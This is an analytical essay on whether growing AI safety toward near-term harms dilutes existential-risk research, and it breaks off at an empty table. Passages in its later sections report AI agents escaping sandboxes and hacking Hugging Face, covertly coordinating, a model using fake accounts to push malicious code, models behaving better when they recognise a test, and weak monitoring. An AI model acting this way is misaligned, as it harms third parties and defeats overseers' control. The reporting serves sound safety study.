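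Applicants who study near-term harms could take up some of grantmakers' time even if they never get a grant. One call for proposals can attract 500 projects, according to 80,000 Hours. If 100 of them concerned near-term harms and each took an hour to turn down, rejecting them would take one grantmaker two and a half weeks. For a grantmaker who handles $30 million a year, that would delay about $1.4 million in grants, less than 0.1% of the money expected in 2026. Coefficient has since closed one of its calls so that staff can spend more time finding founders. This probably matters more to newcomers than the delay would, because people without contacts at a funder relied on open calls, whatever they wanted to study.

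### Jobs and the shortage of generalists

Jobs are scarce mainly because supervisors are scarce, so a newcomer who takes a junior research post may well keep somebody else out. This effect is limited because, according to interviews by MATS, employers in the field already look for commitment to reducing extreme risks, and frontier companies mostly use their own engineers to fill the jobs that put safety methods into products. Hiring managers there also expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, because experienced engineers get more out of AI coding tools, while juniors often accept bad code that someone must later rewrite.

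Some people who run training programmes for AI safety go further and argue that additional researchers now bring smaller returns, especially those outside the top tenth. They think the field is limited most by a shortage of good generalists, people who can manage projects, run an organisation or recruit and organise others. They deliberately make no strong claim that a generalist achieves more than a researcher. They reason that if a shortage of organisers limits the number of researchers, one organiser can put several researchers to work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives the example of an organisation that can hire several more researchers once it has a head of operations. It also reports that many generalist vacancies attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organisation's expectations, while most fellowships select for research skills.

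The claim is plausible but based largely on anecdote, and some of the people making it run programmes for generalists. A post can be hard to fill because the employer's requirements are narrow, so the difficulty of filling it is weak evidence of how much the person hired would achieve. In the MATS interviews, organisations also reported strong demand for researchers who can quickly run experiments on an existing agenda, though many expected people with new research ideas to become more valuable within two years.

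*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that almost no pool of experienced field-builders exists outside the AI safety community. When a reader questioned this, the review's author replied that such people exist but are hard to find and reach. Another reader objected that the environmental, labour and social-justice movements have tens of thousands of experienced organisers, and that the field may be looking in the wrong places. If that is right, broad recruitment could relieve the shortage, provided it brought in organisers and not only more students who want to do research. Organisations can already hire finance and legal staff with no background in AI safety, and an accountant's views on extinction hardly affect their work. Programme managers need to know the field well, so a newcomer's priorities matter more in that role.

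### The case for growing faster

Growth looks more attractive to people who expect very capable AI soon. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that the field may have to expand very fast to solve alignment in time. Coefficient Giving's chief executive writes that by early 2025, better AI models had made safety experiments easier, and funding and talent had become the main limits on technical progress, which suggests that more people and money would now be useful. Coefficient raised its spending on technical safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. He also cites MATS, which began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff and now runs several rounds a year with around 100 fellows each.

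The supply of mentors can grow in the same way, but slowly. Suppose one fellow in ten becomes a mentor three years later. Two rounds a year of 120 fellows each would then produce 24 new mentors a year, about a quarter of the 100 that MATS had in summer 2026. If 24 places in each round went to people who stayed with near-term harms, existential-risk work would gain about 19 mentors a year instead. Grantmaking teams can expand too. Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* guesses that growing any faster could lower quality.

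The effect of broad recruitment therefore depends on whom it attracts. A hundred students who want to study near-term harms and need supervision from alignment researchers would add to the shortage of supervisors, the worst shortage in the field. Ten senior researchers from fairness or computer security could reduce it if they supervised their own students and some of those already waiting, although redirecting established scientists can be expensive. To find out which kind of applicant they are attracting, programmes could ask each one before admission who would supervise and fund their work.

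## How growth changes which problems researchers choose

Researchers can move away from existential risk without changing jobs by picking a different problem. Growth may affect that choice by changing what colleagues discuss, what conferences accept and what companies pay for. It could also lower output per person by slowing down researchers who keep their old problems.

### Flint's argument against aiming for growth

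Alex Flint made a case against pursuing growth in *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*. It responds to an annual survey of alignment research by a reviewer who writes under the name Larks. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The most valuable research is "deep", meaning technical work that really improves our understanding of how to build beneficial AI.
2. Depth is very hard to recognise. Even with several years' hindsight, it is difficult to say which work from 2012 or 2018 mattered.
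3. Most people find it hard to ignore noise, the mass of less important work going on around them.
4. Growth therefore reduces the capacity for deep work by default.

Flint supports the third premise with a comparison to large companies and large codebases. A newcomer to either could in principle do important work and leave the surrounding mess alone, but few people manage it. The second premise matters because researchers who could spot deep papers at a glance would skip the rest. Larks had already complained that many papers amounted to "just use ML to learn ethics" and that peer review was extremely bad at dealing with low-quality work.

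Flint accepts that the field must grow to have any chance of success, but proposes that it grow gradually, as a by-product of aiming for depth.

The argument applies whatever the newcomers study. A thousand new researchers working to prevent extinction would also produce noise, and they would probably produce more of it for existing alignment researchers than a thousand people working on biased software would. The publication studies described earlier found that safety and ethics researchers seldom write together or discuss each other's subjects, so most of the noise that reaches an alignment researcher should come from other safety researchers.

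### Larks's flywheel and a reply to Flint

Flint was objecting to what Larks called a research flywheel. In this model, researchers identify interesting problems, which draws in people who are altruistic, curious or encouraged by signs that the problems are tractable. The researchers then solve some of the problems, the resulting credibility and prestige attract more people, and the cycle repeats.

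Larks wrote this before Flint's essay, but it conflicts with Flint's second premise. Prestige steers people towards important problems only if those who confer it can tell which solutions are important, and Larks's complaint about peer review is a reason to doubt that they can. If they can't, prestige will steer people towards easy problems just as readily.

A commenter named Linda accepted the first premise but disputed the third. She thought noise was much less intrusive than the comparison with a single company suggested. Someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had told her that he essentially didn't read other people's work, and she thought this was normal among people interested in deep work. She saw the pressure to publish constantly as the main obstacle to deep work in academia.

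One researcher's reading habits are weak evidence, especially when that researcher already has an agenda. A student choosing a first problem has to read other people's work to find out what the problems are. So even if noise does little harm to established researchers, it could still misdirect the students who will replace them.

Linda also questioned whether the conclusion follows from the premises, because the effect of growth depends on why people join. Some newcomers care about the mission and need to learn the skills. She was optimistic that a reminder would bring them back if they lost sight of the real problem. She thought ignoring them would create more noise than helping them, because the usual pressure to build academic prestige doesn't serve the mission well. She also expected that telling them to stop would harm the field's culture. Other newcomers are skilled researchers who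 join because AI safety has become interesting and respectable. She feared they could take over the field and change its focus completely, so she proposed bringing in as many committed people as possible while the founders still had an advantage.

Flint largely agreed and narrowed the claim, arguing that the field should welcome anyone who really wants to help, whatever their skill, but should not use prestige to recruit people. Flint thought prestige attracts people who don't care about the mission and tempts those already doing useful work to pursue status instead. Linda replied that some people do care but are too agreeable to join until the subject is socially acceptable, so the net effect of prestige is unclear.

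Researchers on near-term harms don't fit neatly into either of Linda's groups. Someone who studies discriminatory software may be as committed as any alignment researcher, but to a different mission. Reminding that person about extinction would not bring them back to the problem, because it was never their reason for joining the field.

### Prosaic capture

In 2026 a different argument appeared under the name "prosaic capture". As AI models get stronger, companies recruit more safety researchers to make their products safe. The work is technically difficult, interesting and increasingly important, so people have good reasons to take it. Today's models also look more like the advanced systems that researchers used to theorise about, so studying them seems natural. Researchers lose interest in more speculative questions, such as whether a goal-directed AI that accepts correction is the right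 thing to aim for. If a deep theoretical problem remains, fewer people may be working on it just as it becomes urgent.

Researchers on near-term harms need play no part in this. With no newcomers at all, the formula for the amount of existential-risk work reduces to

W = q × X × [1 − d(1 − t)]

Suppose a fifth of 400 existential-risk researchers move to product safety (d = 0.2), output per person stays the same (q = 1), and product safety is worth a tenth as much as direct work (t = 0.1). The total falls from 400 to 328, a loss of 18 per cent. If product safety is worth half as much as direct work, the loss is 10 per cent. Keeping fairness researchers out of the field would not recover any of either loss.

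John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) argues that most safety researchers and activists work on easy problems instead of ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. He calls this "streetlighting", after the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He attributes it more to the appeal of tractable problems than to employers. Hiring may strengthen the pattern, though, because laboratories that do engineering-heavy research select good engineers, who can make quick progress on a well-defined problem without asking whether it is the right one.

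Some of Wentworth's critics compare his complaint with an earlier dispute about AI capabilities. Specialists in language and vision used to insist that neural networks learned only surface patterns and missed the essence of language, but the networks kept improving. They argue that modest experiments on current models might add up to a solution in the same way. The comparison is weak because a method for controlling superhuman AI can't be fully tested until such an AI exists, whereas anyone could see whether a network had translated a sentence correctly.

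AI research tools may also pull researchers toward problems that coding agents handle well. Many safety researchers now rely on these agents, and a project that the agents do badly is slower and looks less efficient. Because nearly everyone uses the same few models, researchers' choices could shift in the same direction. This is conjecture, but funders could guard against it by paying for some research that current models are bad at.

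Researchers also give up speculative work because they change their minds about the risk. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough to keep AI under human control and saw "no point" in more speculative work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. If they are right, moving people to other problems would do little harm. But Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Success with today's models could therefore draw people away from the unsolved problem of aligning superhuman ones.

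### Topic trends in alignment research

If growth or product work has drawn researchers away from theory, the topics of published papers should show some sign of it. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) analysed Alignment Forum posts and preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in *Understanding AI alignment research*. Output rose from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. They used a language model to represent the meaning of each title and abstract as numbers, then used an algorithm to sort the articles into five clusters of similar texts.

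| Cluster | Subject | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | The conceptual and formal basis of the field | 988 |
| Value alignment | Understanding human preferences and keeping AI from acting against them | 670 |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 |
| AI governance | How humanity can manage the transition to advanced AI | 383 |

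The largest cluster, alignment foundations, has 31 per cent of the articles and is where the field began, according to Kirchner and colleagues. Theory was therefore still prominent after five years of fast growth, although totals that combine all years favour the oldest subject. The clusters depend partly on a judgement about how many there should be, and articles in the same cluster don't necessarily share a method or an agenda.

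Theory also depended on very few people. The five most prolific authors on foundations wrote up to 444 of the 988 articles (45 per cent), assuming they never wrote one together. If two or three such authors took product jobs, the amount of theory could fall noticeably while the number of researchers hardly changed. Wentworth was one of the five, so his complaint about streetlighting is partly about the neglect of his own subject.

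Silva and Oduro provide more recent figures. Their study of ten conferences also tracked how the subjects of safety papers changed. The paper counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Subject | 2020 (34 safety papers) | 2025 (1,282 safety papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations and alignment theory | 17.6%, about 6 papers | 0.6%, about 8 papers |
| Interpretability and monitoring | 55.9%, about 19 papers | 32.5%, about 417 papers |
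| Attacking, constraining and testing models | 18%, about 6 papers | 60%, about 769 papers |

At these conferences, theory's share fell by a factor of about 30, but the number of theory papers stayed roughly the same. The 2020 percentages are unstable because a single paper changes them by three percentage points. The study also leaves out the Alignment Forum, where Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work tended to appear, so it can't show what happened to theory overall.

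The number of theory papers held steady, but theory may still have lost papers it would otherwise have gained. The conferences published about 1,250 more safety papers in 2025 than in 2020, and only about two of the additional papers were on theory. If even 2 per cent of them had been on theory, there would have been about 31 theory papers in 2025 instead of eight. The growth was in subjects such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training, which expanded as companies released chatbots. Silva and Oduro classed most fairness research as ethics and left it out of this total, so fairness researchers did not cause the change in subjects.

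### What companies publish

Prosaic capture should be easiest to see in AI companies' own research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were on better ways to train models with human feedback, 19 on interpretability, 10 on robustness and 9 on safety evaluations. Only three dealt directly with power-seeking, the tendency of an AI system to acquire resources or influence, and none dealt with controlling models that may be misaligned.

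Delaney and colleagues also asked how each research area could help a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation and the usefulness of its products. Training on human ratings makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive, so it serves all three purposes. Debate also relies on human feedback, but it is far from ready for use. Delaney's team expected companies to favour methods that bring these benefits sooner and more reliably. They saw less incentive for companies to study power-seeking, because an AI that avoids gaining resources or pursuing goals persistently may be less useful to customers.

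These incentives don't explain every choice of subject. Interpretability was the second most common subject, although improving it helps products only indirectly. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its history and values may be the reason. They found only one paper on "model organisms", which are AI models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study the problem and test remedies. They expected slow progress on this subject without outside support. But by 2026, Transformer had credited this research with many early demonstrations of misalignment, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, had praised it as a testing ground. At least one company was therefore investing in a subject with little obvious commercial value.

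The counts are rough. The study's data missed about half of Google DeepMind's output on one kind of interpretability, according to Arthur Conmy's comment on *IAPS* (2024), Stein-Perlman's post sharing the study. Companies also have reasons not to publish some safety work, since it could help competitors or people trying to defeat the safeguards.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a larger sample in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. From 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, they selected 1,178 on safety and reliability. A language model assigned each paper to one of eight categories. The companies' work on alignment and on testing grew quickly, while their attention to bias declined. Strauss and colleagues conclude that only academics now study ethics and bias in generative AI.

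If research on near-term harms were taking over company safety teams, the opposite would happen. Other present-day problems also received little attention. Only 4 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers, and 6 per cent of the universities', mentioned subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion. Adjusting for shared authorship, the companies produced the equivalent of six papers on behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion, and none examined addiction to chatbots.

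However, the growth in alignment papers doesn't mean that existential risk research gained what bias research lost. Strauss and colleagues defined alignment to include making models "functional, helpful, and harmless" as well as preventing deception and power-seeking, so a paper on making chatbots more polite counts the same as one on a model that resists shutdown. The category also includes several papers on flattery, so some of its research concerns near-term harms. The companies may also have kept more bias research private. Published research fell between 2023 and 2024 at several institutions, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

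Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and ideas about existential risk for focusing attention on the model itself rather than on how people use it. Their categories can't separate these causes, since both would produce more papers on alignment and testing. In Delaney and colleagues' narrower categories, human feedback had ten times as many papers as power-seeking, which hints that commerce had the stronger influence. The evidence is weak because some work on human feedback, including debate, is meant for systems more capable than people.

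### The changing use of "alignment"

Part of the growth in alignment research may come from a change in what people call alignment. Stuart Russell used "value alignment" to mean matching a machine's goals to humanity's values. Paul Christiano, who had previously written about "AI control", adopted "alignment" in 2017 and defined it as building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Neither definition mentions extinction, but people who used the word in those years were mostly thinking about very advanced systems. David Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* describes "alignment" as a name for the hard technical problem of existential safety.

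Krueger dates the change to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 only predicted the next word, so a user who wanted a translation had to write a pattern, such as a list of English fruit names with their French translations, and leave the last translation blank. Alignment techniques taught it to follow plain instructions, which turned it into a product. Many researchers then began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want, rather than the earlier problem of getting them to *want* to do it. A model can follow every instruction in testing and still have goals that would be dangerous in a more powerful system.

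Some researchers deliberately moved to studying everyday model behaviour. Askell and colleagues' *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), from Anthropic, describes most earlier alignment research as highly specialised, limited to part of the problem, or speculative and theoretical. It proposes tackling alignment directly by training a language model to be helpful, honest and harmless. As the title suggests, the assistant was meant for studying the general problem.

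*The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023) compared "alignment" in language-model research to an empty signifier, a term from political theory for a word with no fixed meaning that different groups define in their own ways. In practice, anyone who writes guidelines for human raters has to make the meaning more specific by deciding which preferences and behaviours count. In *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, Casper quotes Christiano's fear that if companies use alignment techniques to make very cautious chatbots, frustrated users may come to think that alignment just means "making AI systems inoffensive". Casper shares this concern but rejects a sharp division between existential safety and near-term work.

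As with "safety", a new meaning for "alignment" can make the field look different without changing anyone's work. A team that improved how language models follow instructions might have called this language processing in 2019 and alignment in 2023. Askell and colleagues did choose a new kind of project, but they said this was because language models had become broadly capable. The change in vocabulary seems to have followed the change in research more than it caused it.

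The word could still influence later choices. Krueger argues that using it in different senses makes the situation look better than it is. For example, when a company calls a model aligned, it means only that the model seems aligned to its staff. A student or funder who hears this may conclude that the original problem is nearly solved and choose a different one. But none of the researchers in Transformer's report who have become more optimistic appears to have been misled by the word. They give technical reasons, such as that models absorb human values from the text they learn from and that companies can correct mistakes from one version to the next.

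To find out whether researchers changed subjects, someone would have to follow the same people over time. Kirchner and colleagues have published their data, so a researcher could list everyone who wrote about alignment foundations before 2020 and check where each now works, what they have published since and which AI systems that work is meant for. If most still work on theory, newcomers account for the change in subjects. If most now test chatbots for AI companies, existential-risk research has lost some of its most experienced theorists, and how much that weakens the field depends on how much their current work helps with more capable systems.

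## Whether work on present harms also reduces extreme risks

Work on present harms also reduces existential risk if it helps make far more capable systems safe. This applies both to a theorist who now tests chatbots and to a newcomer who never thinks about extinction. In the model described earlier, t is the value of work on present harms as a fraction of the value of direct work on existential risk. Nobody has measured t, and it must differ a great deal between, say, securing AI agents and auditing a lender's credit scores.

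### Methods that serve both aims

Interpretability is an obvious candidate for work that helps with both present harms and extreme risks, since researchers in both fields want to trace a model's output back to its causes. But a customer refused a loan may be satisfied with the main reason, while a safety researcher looking for a model's hidden plan needs to know that the explanation leaves out nothing important.

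Studies with human participants can test assumptions that safety methods rely on. Early researchers in explainable AI assumed that seeing a model's reasons would help people make better decisions. Later experiments found that explanations can make people rely on the model too much and decide worse, as *Studying People to Study AI* recounts. The same problem could affect debate, a safety technique in which a human judge chooses between the arguments of two AI systems. If a plausible explanation makes people less careful with today's products, a judge may also be too easily persuaded by a system that argues better than any person.

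Technical researchers seem to value studies with human participants less than sociotechnical researchers do, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 researchers on how useful various methods would be against four risks, including skill erosion and human extinction. For serious current risks, sociotechnical researchers rated methods with human participants 0.74 points above other methods. This advantage was 0.33 points smaller for future risks and 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers, so technical researchers would see almost no advantage (0.09 points) for a serious future risk such as extinction.

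Cost is another obstacle. One interviewee had to abandon a study with human participants that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. The researchers who ran the survey also warn against "human-washing", their term for adding a few human participants to make a study look valid. A poor experiment on trust in chatbots would not help work on present harms or extreme risks.

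Researchers can apply auditing methods from work on present harms to extreme risks more easily than they can get access to the systems they would need to audit. Buolamwini and Gebru could test facial-analysis software because it was on sale. Outsiders can't do the same with a model that an AI company uses only internally, and such a model can already do damage. In July 2026, internal OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after escaping a supposedly secure environment. Rules that give auditors access to unreleased systems would therefore help with both present harms and extreme risks, whoever campaigned for them.

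### A hacking incident from start to finish

Break-ins by AI agents are a near-term harm, and one set of them shows what an ordinary investigation can contribute to work on extreme risks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

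Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 test transcripts. They found three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, noticed a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million (1.9 per cent) for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents but no others as serious. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

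The search method would also be useful against a model that misbehaved on purpose, but this was a weak test of it. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still have caught all four about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴), and Anthropic already knew about the four when it designed the scan. The second stage also relied on Claude to report its own misconduct. That is reasonable for finding accidents, but someone worried about deliberate deception couldn't assume the reviewer was honest.

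Outside scrutiny also helped, because the fourth incident was discovered only when Anthropic was preparing data for METR. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a report on a separate case that August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one run it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is.

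None of this explains why the models acted as they did. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from that letter (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). Newer models behaved better in the institute's scenario, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models recognising that they were being tested (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). If the models recognised the test, their good behaviour is weak evidence of how they would act elsewhere.

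The ordinary investigation produced search tools, disclosures and safer testing, which would also be useful with more dangerous models. It did not settle whether the models' motives were a problem, the question that matters most for existential risk. Public incident databases have a similar limit. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* valued them as indicators of coming risks, but they can't show how common a failure is or which remedies work.

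### Criticism from outside the field

Researchers who don't share the existential-risk community's assumptions can help it by finding its mistakes. Transformer describes a field whose funders, researchers and company staff often live and work in the same few buildings, and where groupthink can be mistaken for truth. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods. If they are right, the field spends some of its scarce research time on problems that outsiders have already solved.

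One group of researchers compares research on scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, to the ape-language studies of about 50 years ago, when scientists read too much into what their animals did. The critics argue that people who already fear rogue AI may also over-interpret odd behaviour, especially when a small, overlapping group of authors writes most of the papers. They take scheming seriously and want stronger evidence for it.

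Safety researchers have reasons for avoiding academic review. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Reviews are also often poor. Researchers outside academia gave David Krueger other reasons, such as already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, or not knowing how to write machine-learning papers.

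A fairness researcher who insists on a control group can improve a study of AI deception without caring about extinction. But much of the criticism Transformer reports comes from specialists in language and machine learning, not from people who study present harms. It therefore supports openness to other disciplines more than a broader set of goals. No one has counted how often outside critics have changed a safety result.

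### Many small harms or one takeover

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that present harms could themselves grow into an existential disaster. If so, work on present harms could reduce extreme risk even if it doesn't help against a separate disaster. People usually picture existential risk from AI as an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk. In accumulative risk, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

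Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040 called the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this world, fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens, and automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem might be manageable alone, but each makes the others worse. For example, a government may respond to unrest with more surveillance, which provokes resistance and then still more surveillance.

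The argument depends on how much one failure raises the chance of the next. Suppose civilisation would collapse permanently only if five systems all failed. If the failures were independent and each had a 20 per cent chance, the chance of collapse would be 0.2⁵, or 0.03 per cent. If the first failure had a 20 per cent chance and each failure made the next 60 per cent likely, it would be 0.2 × 0.6⁴, or 2.6 per cent, about 80 times as high. Halving the chance of the first failure would then reduce existential risk by 1.3 percentage points, compared with less than 0.02 points if the failures were independent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

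The philosopher Toby Ord defends the decisive picture partly by definition. He uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event", so a series of bad events doesn't count, however bad they are in total. This definition doesn't establish how civilisation might end. Kasirzadeh's scenario also has a final triggering event, so the two pictures differ mainly over what makes that event fatal.

A better reply from a defender of the takeover picture is that societies have often recovered from unemployment, propaganda and repression, and people usually respond as a problem gets worse. A hostile superintelligence could prevent recovery because it would anticipate that response and act against it. On this view, the accumulative argument depends mostly on the claim that the damage would be unrecoverable, and a scenario in which many things go wrong doesn't establish that claim. Kasirzadeh could answer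 that AI also weakens the institutions people would need to recover, such as trusted news and working elections.

Some work on present harms would reduce extreme risks under both views. Better security for power grids, for example, would slow a social collapse and deny a hostile AI system one means of attack. Fairer credit scores would do little to prevent a takeover, and it is hard to trace how they would help prevent a collapse. Kasirzadeh accepts that some social risks have no existential implications, so even under the accumulative view, not all work on present harms reduces existential risk.

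### What safety benchmarks measured in 2024

People who doubt that work on present harms does much to reduce extreme risks often say that progress on safety mostly comes from making models better in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each benchmark to the same mean and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. They used this combination, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation, as each model's capability score.

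For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by safety and by capability and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation near 1 means that more capable models also score as safer. A correlation near 0 means that safety scores are unrelated to capability, and a negative one means that more capable models score as less safe. They treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

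| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions used in scalable-oversight experiments | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Questions used in scalable-oversight experiments | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
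| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Biased guesses when facts are missing | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Among the benchmarks associated with existential risk, those for alignment and scalable oversight mostly tracked general ability, so a company could raise its scores just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety. The bias benchmarks mostly measured something other than general ability. By this test, bias research was less likely than much alignment research to duplicate what companies would have achieved anyway.

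A benchmark can be independent of capability and also irrelevant to extinction, so it doesn't follow that bias research did more to reduce existential risk. The result for scalable oversight is also less damaging than it looks. Debate experiments use hard questions, such as those in GPQA and QuALITY, to test whether a weak judge reaches better answers with help. More capable models score higher on these questions, but their scores don't measure how much debate helps the judge.

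Sycophancy is the best example in these results of a problem where work on present harms could also reduce extreme risks, because it harms users now and got worse as models became more capable. A training method that stopped it without relying on users' ratings would help both today's users and the people trying to supervise more capable systems.

Two developments since 2024 have made this kind of test harder to use. Ren and colleagues' method needs capability benchmarks on which models still differ, but Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk assessment. Models may also recognise safety tests and behave better during them. If a safety score partly measures how well a model can spot a test, its low correlation with capability is not very reassuring.

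### Work that companies would pay for anyway

According to a 2026 argument called the "projection problem", much research presented as work on existential risk is really product safety. The argument concerns research that looks in current language models for threats a superintelligent system might pose, such as long-term deception or collusion between AIs. Current models, on this view, can't stay consistent when someone slightly rewords a prompt, let alone carry out a long deception. A model given an artificial conflict between two goals will pick one and reason its way to an alarming answer. Researchers then describe this as a sign of hidden goals, but the argument is that they have found only brittle training.

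Proponents of this argument also say that any company that sells AI needs evaluations, monitoring and attempts to break a model's safeguards. They consider such work valuable but not neglected, so they think donors who want to prevent extinction shouldn't pay for it. The work could even do harm, because safer products spread faster and their revenue pays for more powerful ones. In that case, t in the earlier model would be negative.

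The claims about weak models are out of date. METR (2026) reported in June that agents could, without seeing the source code, recreate some complex programs that would take people weeks. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes OpenAI's agents communicating and collaborating before the attack on Hugging Face. Mythos 5 invented false identities to get its code approved. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities needed for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

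Current models still have weaknesses. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. But the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research. METR thought it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

The distinction between brittle training and hidden goals remains useful. In the hacking tests, people had asked the models to break into computers, and in Anthropic's four incidents the models' instructions described the targets as simulated. Those break-ins are weak evidence that the models wanted anything for themselves. However, an agent can be dangerous without having its own goals, such as when it pursues an assigned goal by forbidden means. Amodei and colleagues illustrated this kind of accident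 with a cleaning robot in 2016, and it now has real victims.

Companies do pay for much of this work, but they may stop once a product is good enough to sell. Anthropic's first search missed some of the relevant transcripts, which were found because of a request from outside. A failure rate that is tolerable for a coding assistant could be disastrous for a system that runs a power grid or trains its successor. Donors can therefore usefully pay for testing beyond what customers demand, or for testers who don't depend on the company's approval. The argument is strongest against grants for routine testing that a company would otherwise pay for itself.

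### Why METR judged the risk low

If the safety work companies do for their products also protected strongly against catastrophe, an outside reviewer should be able to see that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. The argument combined the claims that the models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. The safeguards included sandboxes (closed environments for running models), reviews of code changes and automated monitoring, all of which are also ordinary security practice.

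Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

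This counts against a high value of t for product-oriented alignment work. Years of training models to be helpful and harmless had not given the reviewers a strong reason to expect a much more capable model to be safe. But this doesn't prove that the training fails, because when a model can't cause a catastrophe, nobody can observe whether its training would have prevented one. The review was also relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

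Models' limited abilities reduce risk only temporarily. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published that November and based on much better access to company data, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's own rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. As models improve, the case for safety will have to depend more on methods that METR could not yet rely on.

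### Which kinds of work transfer

This section assesses work motivated by present harms. It treats takeover as the main danger and notes where the accumulative view would change the assessment.

| Work on present harms | Transfer | How firm the judgement is |
|---|---|---|
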